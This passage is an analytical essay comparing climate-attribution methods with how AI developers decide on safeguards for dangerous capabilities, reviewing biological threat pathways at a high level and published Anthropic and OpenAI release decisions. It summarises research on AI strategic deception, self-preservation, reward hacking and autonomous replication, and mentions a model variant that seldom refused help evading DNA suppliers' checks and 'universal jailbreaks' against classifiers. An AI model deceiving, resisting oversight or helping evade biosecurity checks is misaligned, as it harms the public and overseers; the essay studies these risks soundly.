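Prior knowledge greatly reduces false negatives, but only by allowing many more false positives. In the bottom row, the scientist would conclude that storms had increased even if only 7 of the 16 years were active, fewer than expected if nothing had changed. That is reasonable if the 70 percent figure is well founded, since 16 years of data are weak evidence. If it isn't, the data will rarely be strong enough to correct the mistake.

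### Which criticisms hold up

Stott, Karoly and Zwiers (2017), in *Is the choice of statistical paradigm critical in extreme event attribution studies?*, reply that the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods matters much less than Mann and colleagues claim, because either can estimate how likely an event is with and without human influence. This is a good reply to the simulation, since a frequentist who reported the observed frequency at every location would get 60 percent on average, even closer to the truth than the Bayesian estimate.

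Stott and colleagues also warn that general knowledge can mislead when applied to a particular place. Warmer air holds more moisture, so heavy rain should increase globally, but winter rainfall in southwest Australia has fallen because of climate change. AI developers face the same problem. Someone who knew only how well models answer biology questions would have expected them to help novices in the laboratory, but Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices found no significant effect on whether they completed the core tasks.

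Mann and colleagues compare climate research to medicine, where a company has to show that a drug is safe. Stott and colleagues answer that the right null hypothesis depends on who is using the result and how much each kind of error would harm them. Assuming human influence until someone disproves it may suit an international policymaker, but it could lead a regional planner to waste scarce money on defences against the wrong danger. So neither null hypothesis is right for everyone, though this doesn't refute Mann and colleagues, who also appeal to the consequences of error.

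In a January 2015 *New York Times* article, Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, argued that the 95 percent standard makes scientists too reluctant to accept causal claims. She compared it to refusing to gamble in Las Vegas with a nearly 95 percent chance of winning. Schachtman (2015) objects that she confused the significance level with the burden of proof, in *Significance Levels are Made a Whipping Boy on Climate Change Evidence*, published on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's site. Testing at the 5 percent level doesn't mean requiring a 95 percent probability that the claim is true.

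Schachtman, a lawyer, is right about this. In the simulated climate, 11 active years out of 16 aren't statistically significant, but with even prior odds, there is a 71 percent chance that the climate has changed. As in the twenty-task test, that figure depends on the prior, so nobody can tell from a p-value alone whether a claim meets the civil standard. Mayo at first defended Oreskes, reading her as describing an informal standard of proof, but conceded that the criticism applies to the Las Vegas comparison.

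The mistake affects only part of the later argument. Lloyd and colleagues' comparison of the 95 percent level of significance tests with the courts' 50 percent is unfair, but they can fairly compare the IPCC's "very likely" with the courts' "more likely than not", because both are probabilities that a claim is true. Oreskes's basic point also still holds, because a strict significance level produces more false negatives, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences.

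Schachtman adds that the dispute is often about the quality of the data, not chance. He cites the US Environmental Protection Agency's analysis of second-hand smoke. The agency had planned to use a 95 percent confidence level but reported 90 percent. Oreskes defends the lower level because scientists already knew that the smoke contained carcinogens. Even if that is a good reason, the agency should have chosen the lower level when it planned the analysis. Schachtman also accuses the agency of choosing studies selectively, which would be a more serious problem because no confidence level corrects for it.

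### Putting a number on a safety case

Applying the balance of evidence standard to an AI model means combining very different kinds of evidence into one probability. Engineers have tried to do this for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied one method of doing so to an argument that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

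One part of the argument is that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires it to detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within the next five, and shut the model down within one more. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these three claims probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent given the evidence, and also assigned probabilities to four assumptions that connect the evidence and the claims. Multiplying all seven numbers gives about 20 percent. To reach 95 percent for this small part of the argument, each number would have to be about 99.3 percent.

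Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the seven components are independent, and here they probably aren't, since the same staff and budget may support both detection and shutdown. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts (40 percent for a claim that is 60 percent likely) and subtract the total from 100 percent. In this example the doubts exceed 100 percent, so the method gives a minimum confidence of zero. This method doesn't require independence, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the individual chances, however they are related. Barrett and colleagues incorrectly say that it does.

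A more thorough argument can also get a lower score, because every extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, say its absolute values mean little and it is better for comparing arguments. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. A developer therefore shouldn't treat the 20 percent as a real probability and compare it with a 50 percent threshold.

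Barrett and colleagues got their probabilities by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts and to revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel gave seven of the eight objections to the safety case a 62 to 73 percent chance of holding up. Repeated runs gave similar answers, and on 100 general forecasting questions the panel was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus. But 50 copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people who reached their views separately.

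### Combining three weak results

The argument works only if the claims about detection and shutdown are all true. Evidence that a model is dangerous is often structured differently, because any of several results can support the conclusion. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method by Hobbs and Lloyd that handles both structures. The user chooses a "noisy AND" when a claim needs all its supports and a "noisy OR" when each support can raise belief by itself, then enters how much each support matters and how much doubt would remain anyway. The user still has to know whether the supports could all be wrong for the same reason.

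In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model is above the capability threshold, and gives it three tests, on virology, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. All three draw on the same published manuals. There is a 10 percent chance that the answers leaked into the training data, in which case the model passes every test whether it is dangerous or not. Without a leak, a dangerous model has a 60 percent chance of passing each test and a harmless one has a 20 percent chance.

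Counting both possibilities, a dangerous model passes any one test 64 percent of the time and a harmless model 28 percent, so one pass has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. A developer that wrongly treats the tests as independent multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio for each pass.

| Tests passed | Probability of danger, if treated as independent | Probability of danger, allowing for a leak |
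|---|---|---|
| None taken yet | 20% | 20% |
| One of one | 36% | 36% |
| Two of two | 57% | 44% |
| Three of three | 75% | 41% |

Under the balance of evidence standard, the developer would apply safeguards if it assumed the tests were independent, but not if it allowed for a leak. Wrongly assuming independence also makes the result look statistically significant. A harmless model would pass all three tests only 2 percent of the time if the tests were independent, but the real figure is 11 percent, which isn't significant.

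The third pass even lowers the probability of danger slightly. Barrett and colleagues give a formula that explains why. If C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

Given the earlier evidence, new evidence raises confidence in a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than it is overall. After a model passes two tests, the developer should put the chance of a third pass at 75 percent, because a leak now seems quite likely. If the model is dangerous, that chance is only 69 percent, so a third pass would lower confidence that it is dangerous.

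The developer would learn more from a different kind of test. Suppose it replaced the third test with a laboratory trial in which leaked answers wouldn't help, and that a positive result was again 60 percent likely for a dangerous model and 20 percent likely for a harmless one. Three positive results would then raise the probability that the model is dangerous to 70 percent.

The example also shows that significance testing can discard useful evidence. With the leak taken into account, the three passes aren't significant, but they still raise the probability of danger from 20 to 41 percent. If the developer thinks a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, its threshold is 33 percent, so these results should change its decision.

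### Grading evidence without probabilities

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) combined evidence from 19 studies without assigning probabilities. The studies covered eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. These properties include strategic deception (creating false beliefs to achieve a goal) and situational awareness (a system's use of knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is in a test).

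Three of the authors judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had results that would apply outside the experiment. They rated each of these three points "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority decided. A study with any "insufficient" rating counted as "speculative". A study with at least two "reasonable" ratings and no "insufficient" ones made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on what it found. Other studies made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

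Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property and considered how the result would change with stricter or more generous raters.

| Property | Study ratings | Strict raters | Actual rating | Generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
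| Agency (acting and planning on its own) | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation | 1 or 2 each | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is at most "weakly plausible" on current evidence. This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, so it doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely, and a developer can't compare it with a probability threshold such as 50 percent. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues recommend more testing and monitoring in response to weak evidence of a catastrophic risk, which is sensible but doesn't settle whether to apply safeguards now.

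The method avoids multiplying dependent results as if they were independent, but it gives too little weight to additional studies. A property can be "highly plausible" only if at least one study is strong enough to earn that label by itself. Seven assessments of strategic deception therefore produce the same label as the single study of goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations). If several weak studies have different flaws, together they should count for more than any one of them alone.

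Readers could still count evidence twice. One experiment by Lynch and colleagues appears under agency, self-preservation and strategic deception, and one by Greenblatt and colleagues appears under self-preservation, situational awareness and strategic deception. These are the only two studies listed under self-preservation. Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight properties into an overall score, but a reader who treats six "weakly plausible" properties as six separate warnings would count some experiments more than once.

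The result also depends on who does the rating. All three raters agreed on 60 percent of the 75 ratings, and at least two agreed on all but one. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is only 0.24, while Gwet's AC1, another such measure, is 0.67. Kappa is low partly because 79 percent of the ratings were "proceed with caution", so the raters would often have agreed by chance. They may also have seen the same AI-generated comments on the studies, which would make their ratings less independent. For situational awareness, even the direction of the conclusion depends on how strict the raters are.

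### Where to set the bar

Lloyd and colleagues accept that a 50 percent standard produces more false positives than a higher one, and say they aren't claiming that either error is worse. But for someone who has to act on the result, choosing 50 percent means treating the two errors as equally bad. That may be fair when a court decides which of two private parties should bear a loss, but it is harder to defend when a developer would save the cost of safeguards and strangers would suffer the harm from a missed danger.

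A developer can weigh all the evidence together, as the civil standard requires, but set a lower threshold. It can trigger safeguards at 9 percent, for example, if it considers a false negative ten times as bad as a false positive. Lloyd and colleagues allow for this in their discussion of the coronavirus pandemic, where they say it may be better to act on less evidence if a threat is immediate or grave. A low threshold makes the judges' task harder, because they have to distinguish 5 percent from 15 percent, and experts who agree that a danger is unlikely may still disagree about that.

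## Reasoning from storylines when probabilities are lacking

When experts can't tell a 5 percent risk from a 15 percent one, a developer may learn more by asking how the harm would happen and what the model would contribute. Climate scientists have debated this kind of reasoning for more than a decade, mostly as applied to individual floods and storms.

### How to explain a single storm

Climate scientists usually assess how climate change affects a type of extreme event by comparing its probability in today's climate, p₁, with its probability in a climate without human influence, p₀. The risk ratio is p₁/p₀, and the fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p₀/p₁. If climate change raises the yearly chance of a flood from 1 to 2 percent, the risk ratio is 2 and the fraction is one half.

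Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd (2015), in *Attribution of climate extreme events*, accept that this works well for temperature extremes, but it works badly for events that depend on winds and storm tracks. Climate change alters these only slightly compared with their natural variation, and a large change in one run of a climate model may disappear in the next. A scientist who starts from the null hypothesis of no human influence will therefore usually get an inconclusive result, even if the influence is real.

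Trenberth and colleagues propose taking the weather pattern as given and asking how climate change altered its impact. Shepherd later called this the storyline approach. *Severe Weather Event Attribution* (Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd, 2019) quotes his comparison with accident investigation, where several causes usually contribute and the investigator assesses each one given the others. A storyline can describe a past event or a plausible future one.

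Superstorm Sandy, which flooded New York in October 2012, is a good example of the procedure. The scientist first takes the storm and its track as given and looks for what fed it, in this case an unusually warm sea. The scientist then asks which of those conditions climate change has altered. Warming heats the sea, and air can hold about 7 percent more water vapour for each extra degree Celsius (the Clausius–Clapeyron relation). Finally, the scientist compares the storm with a version of it without that change. European forecasters reran their forecasts of Sandy with the sea at its normal temperature, 1 to 1.5 degrees cooler. The track hardly moved, but the storm over the real, warmer sea produced 35 percent more rain.

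Trenberth and colleagues attribute only a third to a half of the extra sea warmth to human activity. If rainfall rises in proportion to that warmth, climate change added perhaps 12 to 18 percent to the rainfall, not 35. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how often storms like Sandy occur.

### The Boulder flood

In September 2013, 17 inches of rain fell around Boulder, Colorado, in about a week. The area usually gets less than 2 inches in all of September. The floods killed at least nine people, and scientists soon disagreed about whether climate change was to blame.

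Hoerling, Wolter and colleagues gave the probabilistic answer in *Northeast Colorado Extreme Rains Interpreted in a Climate Change Context* (2015, first published in 2014). According to *Rising atmospheric moisture from global warming not to blame for 2013 Colorado flood* (2014), an article on a US government climate site, they simulated more than 10,000 five-day September rainfall events in the climate of the late nineteenth century, and as many in the climate of recent decades. In the simulations of recent decades, the air held more moisture, but extreme September rain was less frequent. Hoerling and colleagues concluded that climate change had probably made such an event less likely. Wolter saw no contradiction, because heavy rain in Boulder also requires winds that push moist air up the steep mountains, and the weather systems that bring those winds may be getting rarer.

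Trenberth and colleagues took the storyline approach. In August 2013 the sea off western Mexico was more than 1 degree warmer than normal. An unusual weather pattern then carried moisture north to Colorado, where Denver had its three highest September readings of atmospheric moisture since 1956. They agreed that climate change had no discernible effect on the weather pattern, but argued that the very warm sea and record moisture probably wouldn't have occurred without climate change, so it made the flood worse. They also objected that Hoerling's climate model was too coarse to reproduce the storm. Climate Central (2014) reported Hoerling's reply that the model did account for the warm Pacific and the flow of moisture.

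The storyline's weak step was the source of the moisture. Eden, Wolter and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-method attribution analysis of extreme precipitation in Boulder, Colorado*, traced the moisture back for up to ten days and found that it came mainly from the Gulf of Mexico, not the Pacific. The Gulf has warmed about 0.8 times as much as the world average, and the coastal Pacific about 1.5 times as much. With this correction the storyline still holds, but the effect is smaller. For 1 degree of global warming, the physical law gives roughly 6 percent more moisture instead of roughly 10.

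Eden and colleagues also repeated the probabilistic analysis with more data. Records from 116 weather stations suggested that five-day rain as heavy as in 2013 had become 1.9 times as likely since 1915 (95 percent interval, 1.1 to 4.1). None of their climate model comparisons showed a clear change, and one suggested a possible decrease. They concluded that they couldn't detect a change in five-day extremes, and that anyone reasoning from heat and moisture alone would have overestimated the increase in risk.

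Pall, Patricola and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnosing conditional anthropogenic contributions to heavy Colorado rainfall in September 2013*, combined the two approaches. They simulated the wet week 101 times from the observed conditions, then 101 times after subtracting an estimate of human influence, which left the large-scale weather pattern almost unchanged. Human influence increased average rainfall by 30 percent, give or take 9 points. Warmer air's greater capacity to hold water accounts for only about 9 percent. Pall and colleagues think much of the rest came from a feedback in which heavier rain released more heat, which strengthened the rising air and drew in more moisture.

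Rain reached the observed level in 54 percent of the simulations with human influence and 27 percent of those without it. Given the weather pattern, climate change therefore roughly doubled the chance of that much rain. After allowing for sampling error and for other definitions of a flood-level total, Pall and colleagues claim only that the chance rose by a factor of at least 1.3.

The results of Hoerling and Pall could both be correct, though they look contradictory. Suppose that only this weather pattern can bring so much rain to Boulder in September. The frequency of such floods is then the frequency of the pattern multiplied by the chance that the pattern produces a flood. If that chance has doubled but the pattern has become half as common, floods are as frequent as before. If the pattern has become rarer than that, floods are less frequent, even though climate change made the 2013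 flood worse. Pall and colleagues say that their method can't detect a change in how often the pattern occurs.

### Which mistake each method tends to make

Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), in *Climate Change Attribution*, think that probabilistic methods may understate human influence and that storylines may overstate it. Both tendencies are visible in the literature. Hoerling's study appeared in a collection of 22. Trenberth and colleagues say that more than two-thirds of these studies concentrated on atmospheric circulation and generally found little or no human influence. None of the eight studies of heavy rain or snow worked out where the water had come from. A storyline about heat and moisture, however, leaves out any change in the winds that might have cancelled the effect.

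*Climate Change Attribution* argues that neither method is inherently right or wrong, and that the choice depends on whether overstating harm or understating it is the greater concern in a given context. The lecture slides *Values in Models and Attribution methods for Climate Change in Extreme Events*, by Lloyd, Shepherd and colleagues, compare storylines with cancer screening, which doctors design to miss few cancers even though it causes many false alarms. The slides also suggest that when scientists combine the methods, as Pall did, the two kinds of error tend to balance out. That seems too hopeful, because Pall kept the weather pattern fixed, so the combined method, like a pure storyline, cannot detect changes in how often the pattern occurs.

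Many specialists reacted angrily to the storyline proposal. Some called it a weakening of standards or even an abandonment of scientific method. Peter Stott and colleagues raised the most serious objection in 2016, arguing that scientists who consider only heat and moisture will always find some human role, however small compared with natural variation. Trenberth and colleagues invite this criticism when they write that the question is what role global warming plays, not whether it plays one.

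Winsberg and colleagues reply that a storyline can also end in "no effect" or "less severe", and that it omits the winds only when models of them are too unreliable to use. They argue that critics who cite such models as counterexamples are therefore assuming what they need to prove. This reply is only partly convincing, because although unreliable models can't show that changes in the winds cancelled the extra moisture, nobody can rule that out either. The storyline is sound as a claim about the 2013 flood, where the winds are on record, but not as a town planner's guide to how many floods to expect.

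The two camps also disagree about who suffers from mistakes. Stott warned that a false attribution could lead communities to prepare for the wrong events. Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, wrote that missing a real effect does "no particular harm to climate scientists as a group", whereas a false claim damages their reputation. Lloyd and Oreskes answer that the people most at risk are those extreme weather may hurt. An AI company that chose its trigger rule to avoid embarrassing false alarms would repeat Allen's mistake of judging errors by the harm to those who make them, and it would have more money at stake than climate scientists do.

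Winsberg and colleagues see this as an instance of the old dispute between Rudner and Jeffrey. They argue that scientists who use the probabilistic method still make value judgements, even though they seem to follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. For example, a forecaster might be confident only that the chance of rain is between 50 and 75 percent. If she picks a single number, she is in effect deciding for her client how bad it is to get wet. She can avoid that by reporting the whole range. If she says "at least 60 percent", she gives the client more information but is less sure of being right. Some clients want the more informative forecast and others want the safer one, so her choice of range is a value judgement too.

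In this analysis, Allen prefers confidence and Shepherd prefers informativeness, and neither preference is more scientific than the other. Winsberg and colleagues want scientists to use both methods and to tell their audiences which values are involved. An evaluation team faces the same choice between writing "we found no conclusive evidence of uplift" and "the model would probably get a novice past this step". A reader could take the first sentence as reassurance, although it may only mean that the test was small.

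### From a flood to a threat pathway

Nobody seems to have applied the climate method by name to AI safeguards, so what follows is an argument by analogy. A threat pathway is the series of steps from someone's intention to the harm, much like the descriptions that Gekker and colleagues want test designers to start from. The steps of the climate method have fairly natural equivalents in decisions about AI safeguards.

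| Explaining a flood | Judging an AI model |
|---|---|
| Take the weather pattern as given | Take as given that someone with certain skills and resources is trying to cause harm |
| Find out what fed the rain | List the steps the person must complete |
| Identify which conditions climate change altered | Identify the steps where the model could help |
| Compare the flood with and without the change | Compare people's success at those steps with and without the model |

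Broadly, a novice who wants to make and use a biological weapon has to make a plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent. Evidence already exists for some of these steps.

| Step | Evidence about what a model adds |
|---|---|
| Planning | In the study that CSIS describes, people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol |
| Obtaining materials | With filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help in evading suppliers' checks, but this doesn't show whether its help would have worked |
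| Laboratory work | In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2 percent of novices with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent without it |
| Release | The trials by OpenAI and RAND tested written plans only |

With models from mid-2025, the pathway therefore failed at the laboratory work. Another high score on a planning test would add little support for this storyline, but evidence that a model reliably helps novices complete the laboratory tasks would show that the storyline's hardest step is feasible.

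Hong's trial varied only the AI between the two groups of novices, just as Pall's simulations kept the weather pattern the same and varied the warming. Both studies measure what one factor adds when the other necessary conditions are present, but they can't show how often those conditions occur.

As an invented example, suppose a novice who tries has a 50 percent chance of success at planning, at obtaining materials and at release, but only a 5 percent chance in the laboratory. The chance of completing all four steps is about 0.6 percent. A model that raises the laboratory figure to 10 percent doubles the total to about 1.2 percent. The total would double whatever the other three probabilities were, provided the model doesn't change them, so the developer can estimate the relative increase without knowing them. If the model also raises the chance of success at planning from 50 to 75 percent,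 the total becomes three times the original, which is a reason to test every step where the model could help.

Capability thresholds usually have this conditional form already. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, concerns what a novice could do with the model, not how many novices will try. A developer can therefore judge whether a model has crossed it without estimating the frequency of attacks, which nobody knows. That frequency still matters for the loss ratio.

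But a storyline doesn't determine how much proof the developer should require at the decisive step. If a doubling of success at the core laboratory tasks counts as dangerous, for example, Hong's trial justifies safeguards only at loss ratios above about 12. A storyline narrows a vague question about danger to a specific question about one step, which the developer still has to answer under one of the other three standards.

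Storylines also help developers choose a safeguard. If a pathway to harm depends on the model's help with one laboratory problem, a filter for that problem may be enough, and the developer can leave other biology questions unrestricted. If the model helps a little at every step, a narrow filter won't work.

### Where the comparison with climate fails

A climate storyline usually starts from something that happened. The Boulder flood occurred, so we know that the winds, mountains and wet air combined, and only the contribution of warming is in dispute. An AI storyline starts from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so each of its other steps is also an assumption, and some may be practically impossible for the person in the story. Tokson relies on precedents for the separate steps, which help somewhat, but the fact that someone once completed one step is weak evidence that anyone can complete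 them all.

Climate storylines also rest on known physics. The 7 percent rule was as reliable in Colorado as anywhere else, but there is no similar law for how much a chatbot's answer improves a beginner's laboratory work. Even in climate science, the rule accounted for only about a third of the increase that Pall simulated, and Trenberth and colleagues apparently misidentified the main source of the moisture. People who write AI storylines should expect larger mistakes, and their results will go out of date with each new model.

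The climate scientist Friederike Otto objected that Trenberth's method can't rule out that an event would have happened even without climate change. Lloyd and colleagues reply that storylines address a different question. That reply is reasonable for floods, since it's useful to know that warming made a flood worse even if the flood would have happened anyway. AI developers can't set the objection aside so easily, because a story in which an attacker succeeds using the model doesn't show uplift until someone has checked whether the attacker would also have succeeded with a search engine.

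Attackers also adapt, unlike storms. If a filter blocks one step, an attacker may switch to another model or method. A storyline with a single path will therefore make the filter look more effective than it is.

People also easily mistake vivid detail for likelihood. Each added detail makes a story less probable, since one more thing has to be true, but it often makes the story easier to imagine and therefore more convincing. If a scenario has ten independent details that are each 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 35 percent. A committee that has just read four pages about an attacker working in a garage may well think the scenario is more likely than its details justify.

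Storylines can also produce false negatives. Lloyd and Oreskes favour them partly because they miss fewer real effects, but the analogy with climate is misleading here. Scientists who study floods can start from floods that have happened, while AI developers have to imagine the pathways to harm. If developers write about novices making known pathogens and the model turns out to be most useful to someone else in some other way, their tests won't cover that use and they will apply no safeguards against it. A developer who uses storylines alone can therefore make both errors at once, applying needless safeguards against the imagined danger while missing the real one.

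### Disciplines for writing storylines

Some of these faults can be corrected. Lloyd and Shepherd's slides list five requirements for proving causation in law, taken from a 2005 article by Cranor. The requirements are a plausible causal chain, a list of alternative explanations, tests that could distinguish between them, all the relevant information whichever side it favours, and a demonstration that the cause made the outcome more probable. Courts apply these to harms that have already occurred, but most also suit imagined harms.

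The developer should first label each step as tested, assumed or unknown. In the biological example, only the planning and the laboratory work have been tested in controlled trials, and the laboratory trial used older models. The labels make gaps in a well-written story easier to see and suggest how far the developer can rely on it. A pathway with a couple of assumed steps may justify user checks, but withholding the model should require evidence at every step where evidence is obtainable.

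The developer should also write down, before testing, which result would break the chain, such as "the trial rules out a doubling of success at the laboratory tasks". Finding that novices with the model do no better than novices without it is not enough, because a trial with 153 people can easily miss a doubling. Without a criterion set in advance, supporters of the story can dismiss any result by replying that a more determined attacker would have succeeded.

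Rival storylines are useful because they point to specific tests. In one, the novice learns the technique from videos and the model adds nothing, which is plausible given that Hong's participants rated YouTube above any single AI model. In another, the model confidently gives wrong advice and wastes the attacker's time. A trial with an internet-only group can distinguish both from the original story. Eden and colleagues made progress on the Boulder dispute in the same way, by tracing the moisture to test two rival accounts of where it came from.

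Pall and colleagues warn against what they call over-conditioning, which means specifying an event so exactly that any change to the conditions is bound to reduce it. An AI example would be an attacker who has a laboratory, money, time and every skill but lacks one fact, which the model supplies. The model is decisive in that story only because the writer made it so. A simple check is to relax the assumptions one at a time. If the model stops mattering as soon as the attacker is slightly more or less skilled, the story is little guide to attackers in general.

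Missing pathways are the hardest fault to correct, but a developer can estimate how many are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Similarly, two teams could list threat pathways separately and count how many appear on both lists. If one team lists 12, the other lists 10 and 6 appear on both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training think of the same obvious attacks and overlook the same strange ones.

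## How developers have decided when the evidence was unclear

Developers rarely state what standard of evidence they use, so their decisions are the best guide to it. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published several decisions about models whose dangerous capabilities they could neither confirm nor rule out, usually with enough detail to infer how much evidence they required.

| Model | Threshold | Developer's conclusion | Extra safeguards |
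|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Helping novices make weapons of mass destruction | Could not rule it out | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Helping novices make weapons of mass destruction | Below | No |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI's High level for biology | High, without "definitive evidence" | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks | Could not rule it out | Yes |
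| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Helping create novel chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Could not rule it out | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Crossed | Yes |

These records are like case reports in medicine, in which a doctor describes one patient, the treatment and the reasons for it. They can show how a rule works in practice, but not how often it leads to the right decision. The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the tests, runs most of them, decides what to publish and earns money from the release.

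### Two models, one threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together. Its policy requires safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for any model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explains in its announcement that the policy also requires ASL-3 if the company has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below that threshold, which is the rule-out standard.

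Anthropic therefore relied mostly on rule-out tests, designed so that a poor result shows that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in tests, which are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, are harder to build because they usually involve human trials.

| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices plan how to acquire a weapon | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
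| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% counts as safe, above 80% as dangerous | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% counts as safe, above 80% as dangerous | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' checks | A workable design that evades several checks | Not reached | Not reached |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level |

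In the planning trial, Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the danger out. In effect, Anthropic allowed for sampling error without calculating a bound. The groups had only 8 to 10 people each, and average scores were 25 percent (±13) without a model, 63 percent (±13) with Opus 4 and 42 percent (±11) with Sonnet 4. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, a rough calculation puts the upper confidence bound on uplift at about 4 for Opus 4 and just under 2.8 for Sonnet 4. Under the upper-bound rule, Opus 4 would then have failed and Sonnet 4 would have barely passed, which matches Anthropic's decisions. If the margins are standard errors, both models would have failed.

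Sonnet 4's clearance is hard to reconcile with the rule-out standard for other reasons too. Its scores on both virology tasks fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation. Anthropic commented that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, but staying below that threshold doesn't rule out the danger. The planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further analysis and didn't expect it to change the decision.

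Anthropic seems to have decided on the overall picture. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned both models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 performed about as well as its predecessor. So Anthropic apparently held Opus 4 to the rule-out standard and judged Sonnet 4 on something closer to the balance of evidence. That may well have been sensible, but it isn't what the policy's wording requires.

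### Deciding before the results

Anthropic failed to rule out the danger from Opus 4, so the model's safeguards were required under the company's own summary of its policy. But Anthropic describes them as precautionary and says the policy lets it err on the side of caution.

Anthropic had also partly made the decision before it had the evidence. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company resolved after its previous release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had shown that the protection was necessary. It did so because it wanted the safeguards ready before they were needed and expected to improve them with use. It added that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it.

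These are good reasons, and they change the loss ratio. Once a company has built its safeguards, applying them to one more model takes less work, and if the company learns from running them, that offsets part of the work. A lower probability of danger therefore justifies applying them. But these reasons also make Opus 4 a poor example of a test result triggering safeguards, since Anthropic would probably have applied them even if the scores had been somewhat lower.

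The safeguards were fairly narrow. Separate AI models called classifiers scan requests and answers as they pass and block a small range of material, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic pays people who report a "universal jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the protections, and it can exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy files as large as the weights.

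Anthropic kept the option of withdrawing the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included Opus 4 among its models. If a model counts as dangerous when it doubles novices' success at the core tasks, that trial alone justifies the safeguards only for someone who thinks omitting needed safeguards is more than 12 or 13 times as bad as applying unneeded ones.

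### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and carry out long tasks by itself. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The evidence was mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It had the best score so far on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but that score was below the median expert's 42 percent. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which made it easier for another model to look better. Seven outside experts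 thought the agent could greatly help graduate students, but they also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

No single result would have triggered safeguards in a significance test. OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of gains that each look minor can together bring a model to that threshold. This reasoning avoids the mistake of clearing each model because it isn't significantly better than the last one, but it requires the company to keep track of how capable the first model in the series was.

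Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who believed it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. *Risky Business*, by the biosecurity organisation NTI, praised the rating as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

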